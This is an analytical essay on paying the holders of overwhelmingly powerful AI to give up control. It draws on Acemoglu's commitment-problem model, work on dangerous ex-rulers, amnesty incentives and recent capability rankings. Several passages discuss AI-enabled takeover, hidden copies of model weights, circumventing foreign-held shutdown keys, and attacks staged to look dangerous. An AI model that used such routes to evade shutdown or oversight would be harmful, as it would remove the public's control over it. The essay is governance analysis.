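# Paying holders of decisive AI to give up control

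## What the bargain is and who would be party to it

A buyout of decisive AI is a proposed deal in which whoever controls an overwhelmingly powerful AI system gives up the power to govern others in return for a secure fortune. It is meant to keep advanced AI from concentrating power in a few hands. Nobody has yet made such a deal over AI, but the idea has a precedent in older proposals to pay autocrats to leave office.

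Suppose a company has built a system that can break into any government's networks, design weapons faster than any army can counter them, and police a country without human officers. Its directors could impose their will on any state, including the one where the company is registered. A public body, perhaps set up by several governments for the purpose, makes them an offer. The company hands over the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), the data centres, and the right to decide what the system does. Its owners keep a vast fortune, and the governments promise not to prosecute them, confiscate the money or tax it away. The owners then have no more say over public affairs than other very rich private citizens.

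An AI capability is *decisive* when whoever controls it could impose their will on every rival, including states. The *holder* is the person, company or government that controls it. The *buyer* is the public, state or coalition that offers wealth and safety in return for that control. The buyer could also offer a share of the system's future profits or immunity from prosecution, which the holder may value more than cash. Each side compares the offer with its *outside option*, which is what it gets if they make no bargain. Without one, the company in the example would rule or try to, and the public would live under the company or fight it. If the holder would accept anything above 100 and the public would pay up to 500 to avoid that outcome, any price in between leaves both better off.

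Such a deal can still fail. After the handover, the public body has the AI and the former owners have only a promise, which no one could stop the body from breaking. The owners could cheat too, by keeping a hidden copy of the weights and using it to regain control later. A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain would benefit both sides but fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Here it threatens both promises, as in the double commitment problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu described for rulers and citizens.

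### Wealth, safety and a say over others

A holder may want wealth, personal safety, or a say over how other people live. Most would presumably want some mixture, and the mixture matters because a buyout offers wealth and safety in exchange for giving up that say. The choice is easy for a holder who cares mainly about money, if the promise is reliable. It is not easy for one who wants to remake society, or who believes that anybody else would use the AI disastrously. Some people cling to power because they fear what their enemies will do once they lose it. For them, a sufficiently solid guarantee of safety could replace control, but without one, control is the only protection they have.

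The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a related distinction in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). The paper proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, sell shares widely around the world, while governments regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom separates wants that enough resources would satisfy from positional wants, which concern a person's standing relative to others. In his example, the owner of ten solar systems could satisfy most non-positional personal wants about as well as the owner of a thousand galaxies. No amount of resources settles a positional want, and the wish to rule is an extreme case, since one person can have supreme power only if everybody else lacks it.

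Company law already allows income and control to be separated, at least partly. Bostrom sketches a company with several classes of share, all of which earn profits. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. If every share earned the same profit, a founder who swapped each Class C share for a Class A share would keep all their income and lose 99.9% of their votes. This would be a small-scale buyout of control, though Bostrom does not suggest it, and in his sketch the founders might well receive the Class C shares. The swap is an imperfect model for a buyout of decisive AI, because shareholders' votes bind managers through enforcement by courts and police, and managers with decisive AI might be able to ignore both.

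### Why pay at all

The natural objection is that a government should simply compel the company, and at present it probably could. Bostrom notes that the United States can block a product, halt the development of more advanced models until a company meets safety standards, and use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. The government could also nationalise the company.

These powers work on companies that a state can overpower. A state may be unable to compel a holder of decisive AI, and an attempt that narrowly fails could be ruinous, because a holder who expects arrest has a reason to use the system first. Seizure might also fail to reach data centres and model weights held abroad. Bostrom suggests that AGI companies keep some of both abroad to protect investors against confiscation. For the same purpose, he suggests that a group of foreign governments hold cryptographic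 keys with which enough of them, acting together, could shut down the data centres at home. A holder could also use the data centres and weights abroad to protect its control, so a government that wants to be able to compel it later has some reason to be wary of that arrangement now.

Many people will reasonably object that payment is unjust, because those who built a dangerous machine would grow rich by agreeing not to turn it on everyone else. But people can deserve a reward without deserving to rule. If engineers and investors who kept to the existing rules have earned a large return, that supports paying them and nothing further, just as the inventor of a vaccine may deserve a fortune but not the right to govern those who take it. Someone who thinks the holders have earned nothing can still favour paying them, for the same reason that families pay kidnappers. As with ransoms, however,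 a public known for paying gives others a reason to put themselves in a position to demand payment.

### Buying early and buying late

The buyer could pay every developer before any of them has decisive AI, or pay only the winner afterward. Suppose five developers each have a one-in-five chance of getting there first, and winning is worth 100 to any of them. A developer that cares only about the average outcome would sell its chance for 20, and a cautious one would take less. Buying out all five would therefore cost at most 100, about what the winner alone would demand later. On this crude arithmetic, the buyer saves little by going early unless the developers dislike risk.

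The larger difference is in the buyer's power to refuse. A government that rejects a deal early still has its laws and its army, and it can license or tax the technology to lower what a developer expects to gain by holding out. Once the capability is decisive, a government that refuses must submit or go to war, and the holder may be able to seize the money on offer.

Buying early also has problems. If four of the five developers sell, the fifth has no competitors left, so its price rises from 20 towards 100. The buyer could make the offer conditional on everyone accepting, but then each developer can block the deal and may demand more to sign. It is also possible that none of the five would ever have succeeded, in which case the public has paid to prevent something that was never going to happen. Whether the payment is still justified as insurance depends on how likely one thinks decisive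 AI is.

### Who might become a holder

A company is the simplest case, but the people who formally own or direct it may not be the ones who control its AI. A chief executive or a small group of employees with access to the weights could control the system in practice while the board believes it is in control. A buyer would gain nothing from an agreement signed by people who don't control the system.

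Governments could also be holders, either by building the system themselves or by taking over a company that has built one. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and might therefore make a coup easier. A would-be dictator normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and automation could remove that need. A faction might get hold of such a system before the rest of its government knew it existed. Bostrom cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

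The same suspicion applies to the buyer. If the United States government bought control for itself, about 95.8% of the world's population would have no part in the purchase, by Bostrom's figures, and Americans would be relying on their own institutions to restrain whoever ran the system. Such a sale could replace one holder with another. The buyout is attractive only if the body that receives control cannot easily use it to rule. That condition is hard to meet, and paying the current holder does not meet it.

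### How close the developers are

As of late 2026, no public evidence suggests that anyone has decisive AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own office work, and none met its standard for an employee. Office work is an imperfect guide, because a system that does it badly could still be very good at carrying out attacks. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes another Epoch experiment, in which a model whose weights anyone can download broke into six versions of Firefox, offline and without human help, for about $1,000 each. That result is alarming, but it is far short of showing that a model could overpower a state.

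Several developers are also close together in capability. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a July 2026 analysis by Epoch, which found that the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. That count includes any cases in which a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories over a longer period, from GPT-4's release to a record set in late 2026.

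The leading developer's margin can be tiny. In a table that Epoch AI published in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If a buyer had bought out only OpenAI that June, Anthropic would immediately have taken the lead.

The gap is somewhat wider in newer results, though it may be brief. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with a score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points amount to roughly four months of progress. OpenAI released a successor about a week later, and Hong places the two new models at the top of the index.

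Other rankings show a similar pattern but differ more on who is ahead. On an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Fable 5.2 then passed it with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a test of high-value professional and technical work.

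If a holder emerged soon, it would most likely be an American company, someone inside one, or the American government. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, against about 10% to China. But the leaders are not far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026, although Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

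So any buyout attempted now would be early and would involve several sellers. That could change quickly if a company's AI began to speed up its own research and a lead of months grew instead of closing. Outsiders might not notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post for the evaluation group METR, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. And public rankings cover only the models that companies let others test. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers.

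### What can count as evidence

Nobody is known to have held decisive AI, so the evidence on whether a buyout could work is all indirect. Formal models can establish when a sale of power would be stable, given assumptions about what each side wants and can enforce. Laboratory experiments can test whether people give up power for money, but only at stakes a university can afford. Statistics on departing rulers are relevant to the seller's fear of what happens afterwards. The closest cases in scale are the autocrats, dynasties and one company that received terms for giving up government. AI companies have made real decisions about who controls them, but their systems could not overpower a state. An important difference from the historical cases is that a holder of decisive AI might not depend, as those rulers did, on soldiers and officials who could desert.

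## A formal model of selling power

The Coase theorem gives economists a standard reason to expect that a ruler would sell. According to the theorem, when property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Suppose smoke from a factory costs the laundry next door 50 a year, and a filter would cost 30. One of them will buy the filter whatever the law says about pollution. The factory will buy it if the laundry has a right to clean air, and if the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry will buy it because 30 is less than 50.

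The *political Coase theorem* applies the same reasoning to government. If the parties can make binding deals, they will reach efficient policies no matter who holds power, and power affects only how they divide the gains. A dictator who ruins the economy should then be open to an offer, because his subjects could pay him more than he now extracts and still be better off once they recover the lost output.

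Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that politics often fails to work this way. In Korea, one of his examples, North and South had about the same income per head in 1950, roughly $770 in 1990 dollars. By the late 1990s it was about $12,150 in the South and $1,180 in the North. He accepts that the northern leaders may at first have believed in their policies, but thinks that by the 1990s at the latest they could see the results and kept the system because it served them. If the theorem held, somebody should have bought them out with part of the gains from reform.

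Korea is good evidence that a wasteful regime can survive for decades, but weaker evidence about why nobody bought out its leaders, who may have feared prison or preferred ruling to any amount of money. Acemoglu's explanation is that nobody could have enforced the promises in such a deal. His model leaves out the other obstacles to test whether this one alone can block a deal.

### The ruler, the citizens and the order of play

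The model has one ruler and many identical citizens, and it runs for infinitely many periods. In each period the citizens choose how much effort to put in and whether to work openly or in hiding. Open work with effort e produces e^(1−α), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the returns to effort diminish. Each unit of effort lowers a citizen's payoff by 1 − α. The ruler can take everything that citizens produce openly. He can't take what they produce in hiding, but the same effort there yields only b^α times as much, with b less than 1. Natural resources bring in a further income R, which nobody can hide from the ruler.

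Both sides value a payment next period at β times the same payment now, so a β close to 1 means that they are patient. A rival may also replace the ruler at the end of any period, with probability q. Within each period, events happen in this order:

1. The ruler decides whether to give up power. If he does, there are no more rulers, and nobody can tax the citizens against their will.
2. The citizens decide how hard to work, and whether to work in the open.
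3. A ruler who is still in power sets the tax. If he has given up power, a citizen decides how much everyone will pay him, an amount called S.
4. Everyone consumes what they have.

Citizens therefore have to work before they know the tax, and a ruler who sells has to give up power before he receives any payment.

Acemoglu keeps the model general, but a numerical example makes it easier to follow. Let α = 0.5, b = 0.4, β = 0.9 and R = 0.1, and suppose for now that no rival threatens the ruler. A citizen who works in the open does best with an effort of 1, which produces 1 and costs 0.5, leaving 0.5. A citizen who works out of sight does best with an effort of 0.4, which produces 0.4 and costs 0.2, leaving 0.2.

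Without a deal, the citizens expect the ruler to take whatever he can see, so they hide their work. Each period, he collects 0.1 in resource income and they keep 0.2 from their work, for a total of 0.3. If they worked in the open, the total would be 0.6, with 0.5 from work and 0.1 from resources. A bargain could therefore create an extra 0.3 per period, which is α(1 − b) in the general model.

### The sale when promises bind

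Now suppose a court could force the citizens to pay. The ruler gives up power in return for S every period, and the citizens, who no longer fear seizure, work in the open. His income from ruling is 0.1, so he accepts any S above that. The citizens keep 0.6 − S and would otherwise have 0.2, so they accept any S below 0.4. Any payment between 0.1 and 0.4 leaves both sides better off.

The price depends on the two sides' bargaining power. Acemoglu's formula for the payment per period is S = R + (1 − θ)α(1 − b), where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures the citizens' bargaining power. The ruler always gets at least R, because he can collect that without anyone's cooperation. With equal bargaining power, S is 0.25. When β is 0.9, a permanent income is worth ten times its amount per period, so the ruler exchanges power worth 1 for a pension worth 2.5, and the citizens' position improves from 2 to 3.5.

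A ruler who fears being replaced by a rival should accept a lower price for giving up power. If he faces a 10% risk of replacement each period, his income from ruling is worth only about 0.53 in total, the same as a secure pension of 0.053 a period. In Acemoglu's own calculation, the replacement risk doesn't affect the price, because he discounts the payments to a former ruler by the same risk. That would be right if a former ruler could lose his pension as easily as a sitting ruler can lose power. But a threatened ruler can't get a secure income by staying, so he should be willing to give up a good deal for a pension that would survive the next coup.

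### Why the ruler refuses

Without the court, the sale fails. Once the ruler has left, he can no longer tax or punish the citizens, so they gain nothing by paying him 0.25. They set S at zero and keep the whole 0.6. The ruler foresees this and stays, because he would get nothing by leaving and already has 0.1. A larger offer would not change his mind, since he expects to receive none of it.

In the bare model, the citizens can't pay the ruler before he leaves, because they have no savings and a whole period's output is only 1.1. Even if they had savings and paid him 2.5 up front, the full value of the pension, he would then lose 0.1 a period by giving up power and gain nothing further, so he would keep both the money and the power. The citizens can foresee this, so they don't pay. (A ruler who can take everything might also seize the savings.) Splitting the deal into stages, with a little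 power exchanged for a little money each time, lowers the stakes at each stage, but whoever acts second in the last stage still gains by cheating.

Acemoglu calls this a *double commitment problem* in the published version of the paper, *Why not a political Coase theorem?* (2003). Rulers cannot make binding promises while they hold power, and citizens cannot bind themselves to pay a ruler who has lost it. The state can enforce an ordinary contract against either party, but here one of the parties controls the state, and no stronger body can enforce the contract.

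The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded a Nobel prize for this line of research, and its *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) describes both halves of the problem. It also cites strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic slumps and mass protest. That evidence fits the model, because rulers who cannot sell power would give it up only under pressure. But it is equally consistent with rulers not wanting to sell.

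### Self-restraint as an alternative

Acemoglu next lets the citizens respond to the ruler's past actions. They work in the open as long as he takes no more than an agreed tax T. If he ever takes more, they go back to hidden work permanently.

If the ruler breaks the agreement, he seizes 1.1 at once and then gets 0.1 a period, worth 2 in total. If he keeps it, he gets the tax T every period forever, worth 10T. So he keeps the agreement if T is at least 0.2, and the citizens accept it if T is at most 0.4. A tax of 0.25 satisfies both conditions and gives each side exactly what it would have had under an enforceable sale.

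| Outcome | Who holds power afterwards | Ruler, per period | Citizens, per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Ruler | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sale, and the citizens pay 0.25 | Citizens | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Sale, and the citizens pay nothing | Citizens | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ruler keeps to a tax of 0.25 | Ruler | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Ruler breaks the agreement | Ruler | 1.10 once, then 0.10 | −0.50 once, then 0.20 |

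The arrangement is more fragile when the ruler might lose office anyway. Full effort by the citizens is sustainable only if

1 − β(1 − q) ≤ α(1 − b).

The left side is the gain from seizing the citizens' output once, spread over the time the ruler can expect to stay in office. The right side is the most that cooperation can add to his income each period. Resource income drops out because he collects it either way. In the example, the right side is 0.3, and the condition holds as long as the risk q is below about 22% a period. If q is 10%, the citizens would have to let the ruler take at least 0.29 to keep him from seizing their output.

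A weaker version still works when the risk is somewhat above 22%. If the risk is 25%, the ruler would rob citizens who worked at full effort, but he would hold back if they kept their effort to about 0.83, because there would be less to steal. Each citizen would individually prefer to work harder, so the tax has to discourage work. Acemoglu suggests that this may be why governments sometimes use taxes that seem needlessly wasteful. If the risk is above about 30%, the citizens go back to hiding everything.

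A secure ruler is thus easier to trust than an insecure one, if he is patient. Rivals who threaten him weaken his reasons to behave well, but they also lower the price at which he should be willing to sell. Anyone who puts pressure on a holder of decisive AI to lower his price therefore risks making him less trustworthy.

Self-restraint is efficient in the model, but it transfers no power. The ruler still sets the tax every period, and the citizens' only protection is their threat to hide their work. The model leaves out what is wrong with this, because its citizens care only about consumption and effort. Real people may mind being ruled even by someone who treats them well, and their ruler could change his mind or leave power to a worse successor. The threat to withhold work also does little to restrain a ruler who gets nearly all his income from R, as the owner of machines that replace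 human labour might.

Repeated interaction does little to make citizens keep their promises to a ruler who has sold them power. It can keep a ruler who stays in power honest because citizens remember broken promises and can withdraw their cooperation. A former ruler has nothing to withdraw if the citizens break theirs.

### Checks on a ruler who stays

Acemoglu adds a limited form of constitutional control to the model. After the ruler sets the tax, the citizens can try to remove him. The attempt imposes a loss on them and succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, he forfeits that period's takings and a new ruler replaces him. If the loss from attempting removal is small enough, the citizens will try it whenever he seizes everything.

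In the example, setting p to 0.5 lowers the minimum tax that keeps the ruler honest from 0.2 to about 0.06. A ruler with a β of 0.6 would normally be too impatient to restrain himself, but even a one-in-four chance of removal would be enough to make him do so. The citizens never have to use their power to remove him, because he expects that they would use it if he robbed them.

The citizens use this removal power only against a ruler who cheats. The outside threat q gives him no reason to be honest, because a rival may overthrow an honest ruler as readily as a thief. A threat that depends on cheating would help the public restrain a holder of decisive AI, but such a holder is by definition very hard to remove, so p is close to zero. Somebody would have to build in the means of removal earlier. The shutdown keys that Bostrom suggests giving to foreign governments are one candidate, if the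 holder could not find a way around them.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The model assumes that the throne disappears once the ruler steps down, so a sale ends rule for good. This assumption, among others, matters a great deal for a buyout. In practice somebody else may take the throne, which is a serious worry when several companies are close to the same capability.

In the example, suppose, generously, that promises bind and the citizens pay a single sum at the start. The old ruler wants at least 1. If no new ruler can ever appear, the sale is worth up to 4 to the citizens. If a new ruler appears with a probability of 40% each period, the sale is worth only about 0.87 to them, so no price suits both sides. Paying the old ruler to leave would then make sense only if the citizens had some way to keep a new one from taking power.

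The model also leaves out any pleasure in ruling. Suppose holding office is worth an extra v per period to the ruler, beyond the income. He then wants at least 0.1 + v to leave, while the citizens still offer at most 0.4, so a v above 0.3 makes a sale impossible even with perfect enforcement. He is no harder to restrain than before, though, because he gets v whether he takes a moderate tax or everything. If citizens can remove him for cheating, v gives him an additional reason to behave. People who love power would be poor candidates for a buyout, but they might still keep to limits if they could lose office by breaking them.

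The model depends most on the assumption that nobody can enforce the deal, which is more extreme than it needs to be. The sale fails with no enforcement, but in the example a little enforcement would be enough for it to go ahead. If the price is 0.4 a period and there is a one-in-four chance that some outside body makes the citizens pay forever, the ruler expects 0.1 a period and is as well off as if he had stayed. If the chance is higher than one in four, he should sell.

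That figure is too optimistic for most real rulers, because the model's ruler doesn't mind risk and has only poverty to fear. Suppose citizens who refuse to pay will also imprison him, and that prison is as bad for him as losing 1 a period. He would then need an almost 80% chance that they would keep the bargain. An enforcer who could guarantee his physical safety but not his payment would bring the figure back down to 25%. A frightened seller may value that guarantee more than a larger pension.

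Whether any such enforcer exists depends on timing. Before a company has decisive AI, courts can hold it to a contract and make other private parties pay it. If the buyer is the government, the company must rely on the courts being independent or on help from foreign states. After a handover of decisive AI, there may be no court able to compel the new controller. Acemoglu's assumption is too strict for an ordinary commercial sale, but it becomes accurate after such a handover, when the stakes are highest.

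### Constitutions, reputation and who gets to bargain

Acemoglu allows that political promises can sometimes be credible. He writes that how far the political Coase theorem applies depends on whether constitutions and other institutions can make commitments possible, and on how well reputation can replace enforceable contracts. He cites Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that the seventeenth-century English Parliament served as a commitment to low taxes. He and James Robinson had earlier argued that rich European elites extended democracy in the nineteenth century to commit themselves to future redistribution.

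In the second case, the elites made their promise believable by giving power to the people who were to benefit from it. In a buyout, the beneficiary is the former ruler, who would have to keep enough power to protect his pension, perhaps a veto over changes to the law that provides it, but too little to govern. This would be hard to arrange, because the veto would protect him only if the new government could not ignore it, and he might then be able to use it for other purposes.

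Who writes the rules also matters. Acemoglu observes that citizens designing a political system will choose one in which nobody can tax them at will, while a ruler or small elite will keep that power for themselves. He calls the point trivial, but it is a reason to write the rules for decisive AI before anyone has it, when no party can dictate them.

Concern for its reputation could lead the buyer to keep its promise. If a government cheats one seller, others may refuse to deal with it, or lenders may stop trusting it. In the example, the citizens would keep paying the pension of 0.25 if stopping would lose them at least 0.28 a period from the next period onward. The loss has to be larger than the pension because it starts later. The public might well lose that much if it expects to negotiate with several more AI developers, but it has much less to lose once it has bought out the last one,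 so its promise is weakest then.

Roger Myerson's *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) gives a reason why a ruler might set up constitutional limits on his own power. A leader who competes for power needs supporters, and they want rewards after the victory, when he will be tempted to withhold them. In Myerson's model, a leader can recruit only limited support if no third party can judge him. He becomes stronger by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down if he cheated one of them, because people will then fight for him.

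This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can hold a ruler to a promise, since here the ruler's own followers do it. But the court protects his supporters and has no evident reason to protect the rest of the population. It also works only while he needs his supporters. A holder whose AI could do the work of soldiers and officials would have less reason to create such a court and less to fear from an existing one.

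Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, raises a different objection, arguing that Acemoglu describes politics correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the Coase theorem. On Holcombe's reading, the theorem implies that when resources don't go to their best use, transaction costs (the costs and obstacles of making a deal) are the reason. It does not predict that resources will go to their best use. This is largely a dispute about words, since Acemoglu presents the commitment problem as the transaction cost that blocks political bargains.

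Holcombe's account of who gets to bargain is more useful. The 535 members of the United States Congress are few enough to know one another and make deals, and well-placed lobbyists and business leaders can join in, but most of the public cannot. He compares the public to people living near a steel mill, who breathe its smoke but have no part in the trade between the mill and its customers. This problem cannot arise in Acemoglu's model because the citizens are identical and act together. In a real buyout, officials would negotiate on the public's behalf with a company whose executives they may already know. The two groups could reach an agreement that both would keep, in which the public pays the company's owners a fortune and the officials receive the AI.

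Acemoglu calls the paper a preliminary attempt and accepts that obstacles other than commitment may block political bargains. In the published version, he adds that he considers only agreements in which both sides behave the same way in every period, and that in similar settings he finds that agreements which change over time do better. This leaves some hope for a gradual handover, in which the tax, the pension and the division of power all shift as the two sides test each other. The simple model doesn't rule out such a handover, but it doesn't show how to design one.

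## Models of the dangerous ex-ruler and of amnesty as an incentive

Even if the buyer fully intends to pay, which removes the obstacle to the sale in Acemoglu's model, the ruler may refuse because his successors may want him dead. The prospect of a rich retirement may also do harm before he receives the offer, by encouraging him to seize power or to behave worse once he has it.

### Why a successor might kill a harmless-looking ruler

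In *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* (2016), the political scientist Alexandre Debs studies the danger to the ruler's life. His central idea is that military dictators are specialists in violence and often remain a threat to whoever replaces them. The model, as he summarises it, has one leader and several rival factions. The leader first decides whether to democratize. The players then decide whether he leaves office and, if he does, whether to eliminate him. The survivors then divide a dollar.

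The new ruler kills the old one because the old one cannot credibly promise to demand little later. Suppose the prize is 100, and a deposed general with loyal troops could later force the new ruler to give him 40. If the new ruler kills him now, he loses only 25, through reprisals and reduced support, so he is 15 better off. Both men would be better off still if the general promised to ask for only 10 and kept his word. But once he was safe he could demand 40, so the new ruler has no reason to believe him. A civilian who could never extract more than 10 would survive, because the new ruler would lose more by killing him than by giving him the 10.

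The strength that protects a ruler in office therefore endangers him after he leaves. Debs also finds that stronger leaders are more likely to democratize, because they would be in the most danger under another dictator and so gain the most from elections. Elections make skill at violence less useful for winning office, so an elected successor has less to fear from a general who has left power, and would lose popularity by killing him.

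The historical record fits this account. Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* gives Debs's figures for 1946 to 2004. Autocratic successors killed 28 of 203 military dictators (14%) and 21 of 275 other dictators (8%). Democratic successors killed none of the 96 dictators they replaced. At the autocratic rates, about ten of them would have been killed, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Selection is more plausible, because the dictators who allowed elections may have been those who had fewer enemies or had already made a deal.

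For a former holder of decisive AI, the equivalent of loyal troops would be a hidden copy of the model weights and engineers willing to run it. The payment could make him more dangerous, since he could use a vast fortune to rent many data centres. A buyer that suspected a hidden copy would have a reason to imprison him even if it had meant to leave him alone. He is safer if he can prove he kept nothing, or if the buyer's systems soon become so much better that an old copy no longer matters. In either case he loses whatever he might have used to make the buyer keep paying.

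Debs's reason for hope also depends on the ruler being afraid. In his model, a dictator can stay in office unless others threaten him with violence. A holder of decisive AI whom nobody could threaten would not need a gentler successor. But a holder with a rival only a few months behind might want rules under which having the best AI no longer decides who governs.

### Amnesty and the ruler who makes himself worse

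Governments want to deter would-be tyrants by threatening severe punishment. But once a tyrant is in power and killing people, the same governments may want to offer him amnesty if he will leave. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2014) model this conflict in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?* and find that a ruler can exploit it.

The ruler in the model can hold office for two periods and chooses how many crimes, x, to commit in each. He gains θ log x from them, either because he enjoys them or because repression lets him keep stealing. Only he knows θ, which measures how much he wants to commit them. He spends γx on soldiers and equipment, and his expected punishment is φx, the severity of the sentence multiplied by the chance that he ever receives it. If nothing else affects his choice, he commits θ/(γ + φ) crimes each period.

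The authority, here the international community, sets φ at the start. People who want power then decide whether to bear the cost of seeking it. After the winner's first period, the authority looks at what he has done and decides whether to offer him amnesty for leaving at once. If he accepts, the crimes stop; otherwise, he rules for the second period and may then face trial.

Granting amnesty leaves the authority worse off by Λ, because it breaks the authority's threat and encourages future rulers. The firmer the threat was, the larger Λ is. The authority therefore offers amnesty only when it expects the ruler's second-period crimes to be at least Λ. It has to guess those from his first-period crimes, so a ruler who anticipates this may commit more crimes than he wants to, just to look bad enough to be offered amnesty.

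For example, suppose γ and φ are both 0.5, Λ is 6, all values of θ up to some maximum are equally common, and an amnesty is worth 1.23 more to the ruler than staying and risking trial. The model then gives a threshold of 8 crimes. A ruler with a θ of 6 would prefer to commit 6 crimes each period, but he commits 8 in the first and leaves with an amnesty. The authority knows that some rulers who reach 8 are pretending. It still offers amnesty because it expects rulers who reach 8 to commit 6 more crimes on average if they stay, which it considers exactly as bad as granting an amnesty.

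Now suppose the authority sets up a permanent court, which raises φ to 0.75 and Λ to 8. The threshold goes up to about 10.

| Ruler's θ | Crimes under the weaker threat | Crimes under the stronger threat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, then 3 more, then risk of trial | None, since he doesn't seek power |
| 6 | 8, then amnesty | 4.8, then 4.8 more, then risk of trial |
| 8 | 8, then amnesty | 10, then amnesty |
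| 15 | 15, then amnesty | 12, then amnesty |

The stronger threat keeps the mildest ruler out of politics and restrains the worst one. The ruler with a θ of 8 commits two more crimes because he now has to do more to qualify. The ruler with a θ of 6 no longer finds qualifying worthwhile, so he stays for both periods and does more total harm than before. Fewer bad people seek power, but those who still do are worse on average. Larcom and colleagues conclude that the net effect could be good or bad, depending on how common each type of ruler is.

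They call the incentive to behave worse the "Terminator effect", after the nickname of the Congolese rebel Bosco Ntaganda. His forces attacked the city of Goma after it emerged that the government would enforce an indictment by the International Criminal Court (ICC), and a spokesman said the rebels wanted only to make the government negotiate. They also cite Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, whom the ICC indicted in 2005. He refused to sign a peace treaty in 2008 unless the court dropped the charges, and his forces then began a major offensive.

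These cases are suggestive at best. Kony's offensive came three years after his indictment, and either man might have been fighting to survive or to win. The method did not work for Ntaganda either. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2013) report in an earlier draft that he surrendered in March 2013 when a rival rebel group was trying to kill him.

The model is more troubling for a buyout than for a bare amnesty, because a buyout is meant to be generous. Suppose the authority in the example adds money, so that the ruler gains 3 by leaving instead of 1.23. Many more rulers then find it worthwhile to pretend, so the authority discounts what it sees, and the threshold rises from 8 crimes to about 9.2. A ruler with a θ of 3, who would have committed 3 crimes in the first period, now commits 9.2.

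An AI developer could face the same temptation. If the public will pay only for a system that could overpower a state, a company whose system falls somewhat short has a reason to make it look more dangerous, perhaps by using it to attack something. This temptation exists only if the buyer has to judge how dangerous the system is from the damage it does. If inspectors could test the system directly, and the payment depended on their results, an attack would earn the company nothing. But inspection would not stop people from building dangerous systems in order to sell them.

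An amnesty does more harm than good when it encourages more crimes than it prevents. The crimes it encourages include those committed by rulers trying to qualify for it and by people who later seek power because they expect a safe and comfortable exit. The balance also depends on who takes over. For simplicity, Larcom and colleagues assume that the successor commits no crimes, but their earlier draft includes a counterexample. Saudi Arabia housed Idi Amin of Uganda and paid him a monthly sum to stay out of politics, but his successor, Milton Obote, was responsible for more deaths than Amin.

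They advise applying new punishments only to rulers who take power after the punishments exist, since a threat cannot deter someone from a decision already made. For AI, this favours announcing penalties for seizing power well before anyone is able to seize it. An amnesty could similarly cover only acts before a fixed date, so that nobody would have a reason to commit more crimes to earn it. But if the holder became more dangerous after that date, the authority would have the same reason as before to extend the amnesty, and the holder would know this.

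### A price that rises with each misdeed

Delaying a ruler's exit can also make his misdeeds worse. The economist Kaushik Basu met Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, in 2013 and later wondered how a man who had overthrown a dictator became one himself. In *The morphing of dictators*, Basu (2023) models how each misdeed makes leaving office more dangerous for the ruler and so leads to a larger misdeed in the next term.

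In each term the leader chooses how much wrong to do, a number e between 0 and 1. For simplicity, e is also his chance of keeping office. Another term is worth x to him, leaving is worth y, and guilt costs him r(e), which rises faster and faster. Looking only one term ahead, he chooses the e that makes

xe + y(1 − e) − r(e)

as large as possible. He overlooks the fact that wrongdoing this term lowers y in the next, because it gives prosecutors more to charge him with.

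Suppose x is 10, y starts at 6, and r(e) is 12e². In the first term he chooses e = 1/6. If wrongdoing at that level reduces y, the value of leaving, from 6 to 2, he chooses 1/3 in the second term. If y keeps falling by 4 each term, he chooses 1/2 in the third and 2/3 in the fourth.

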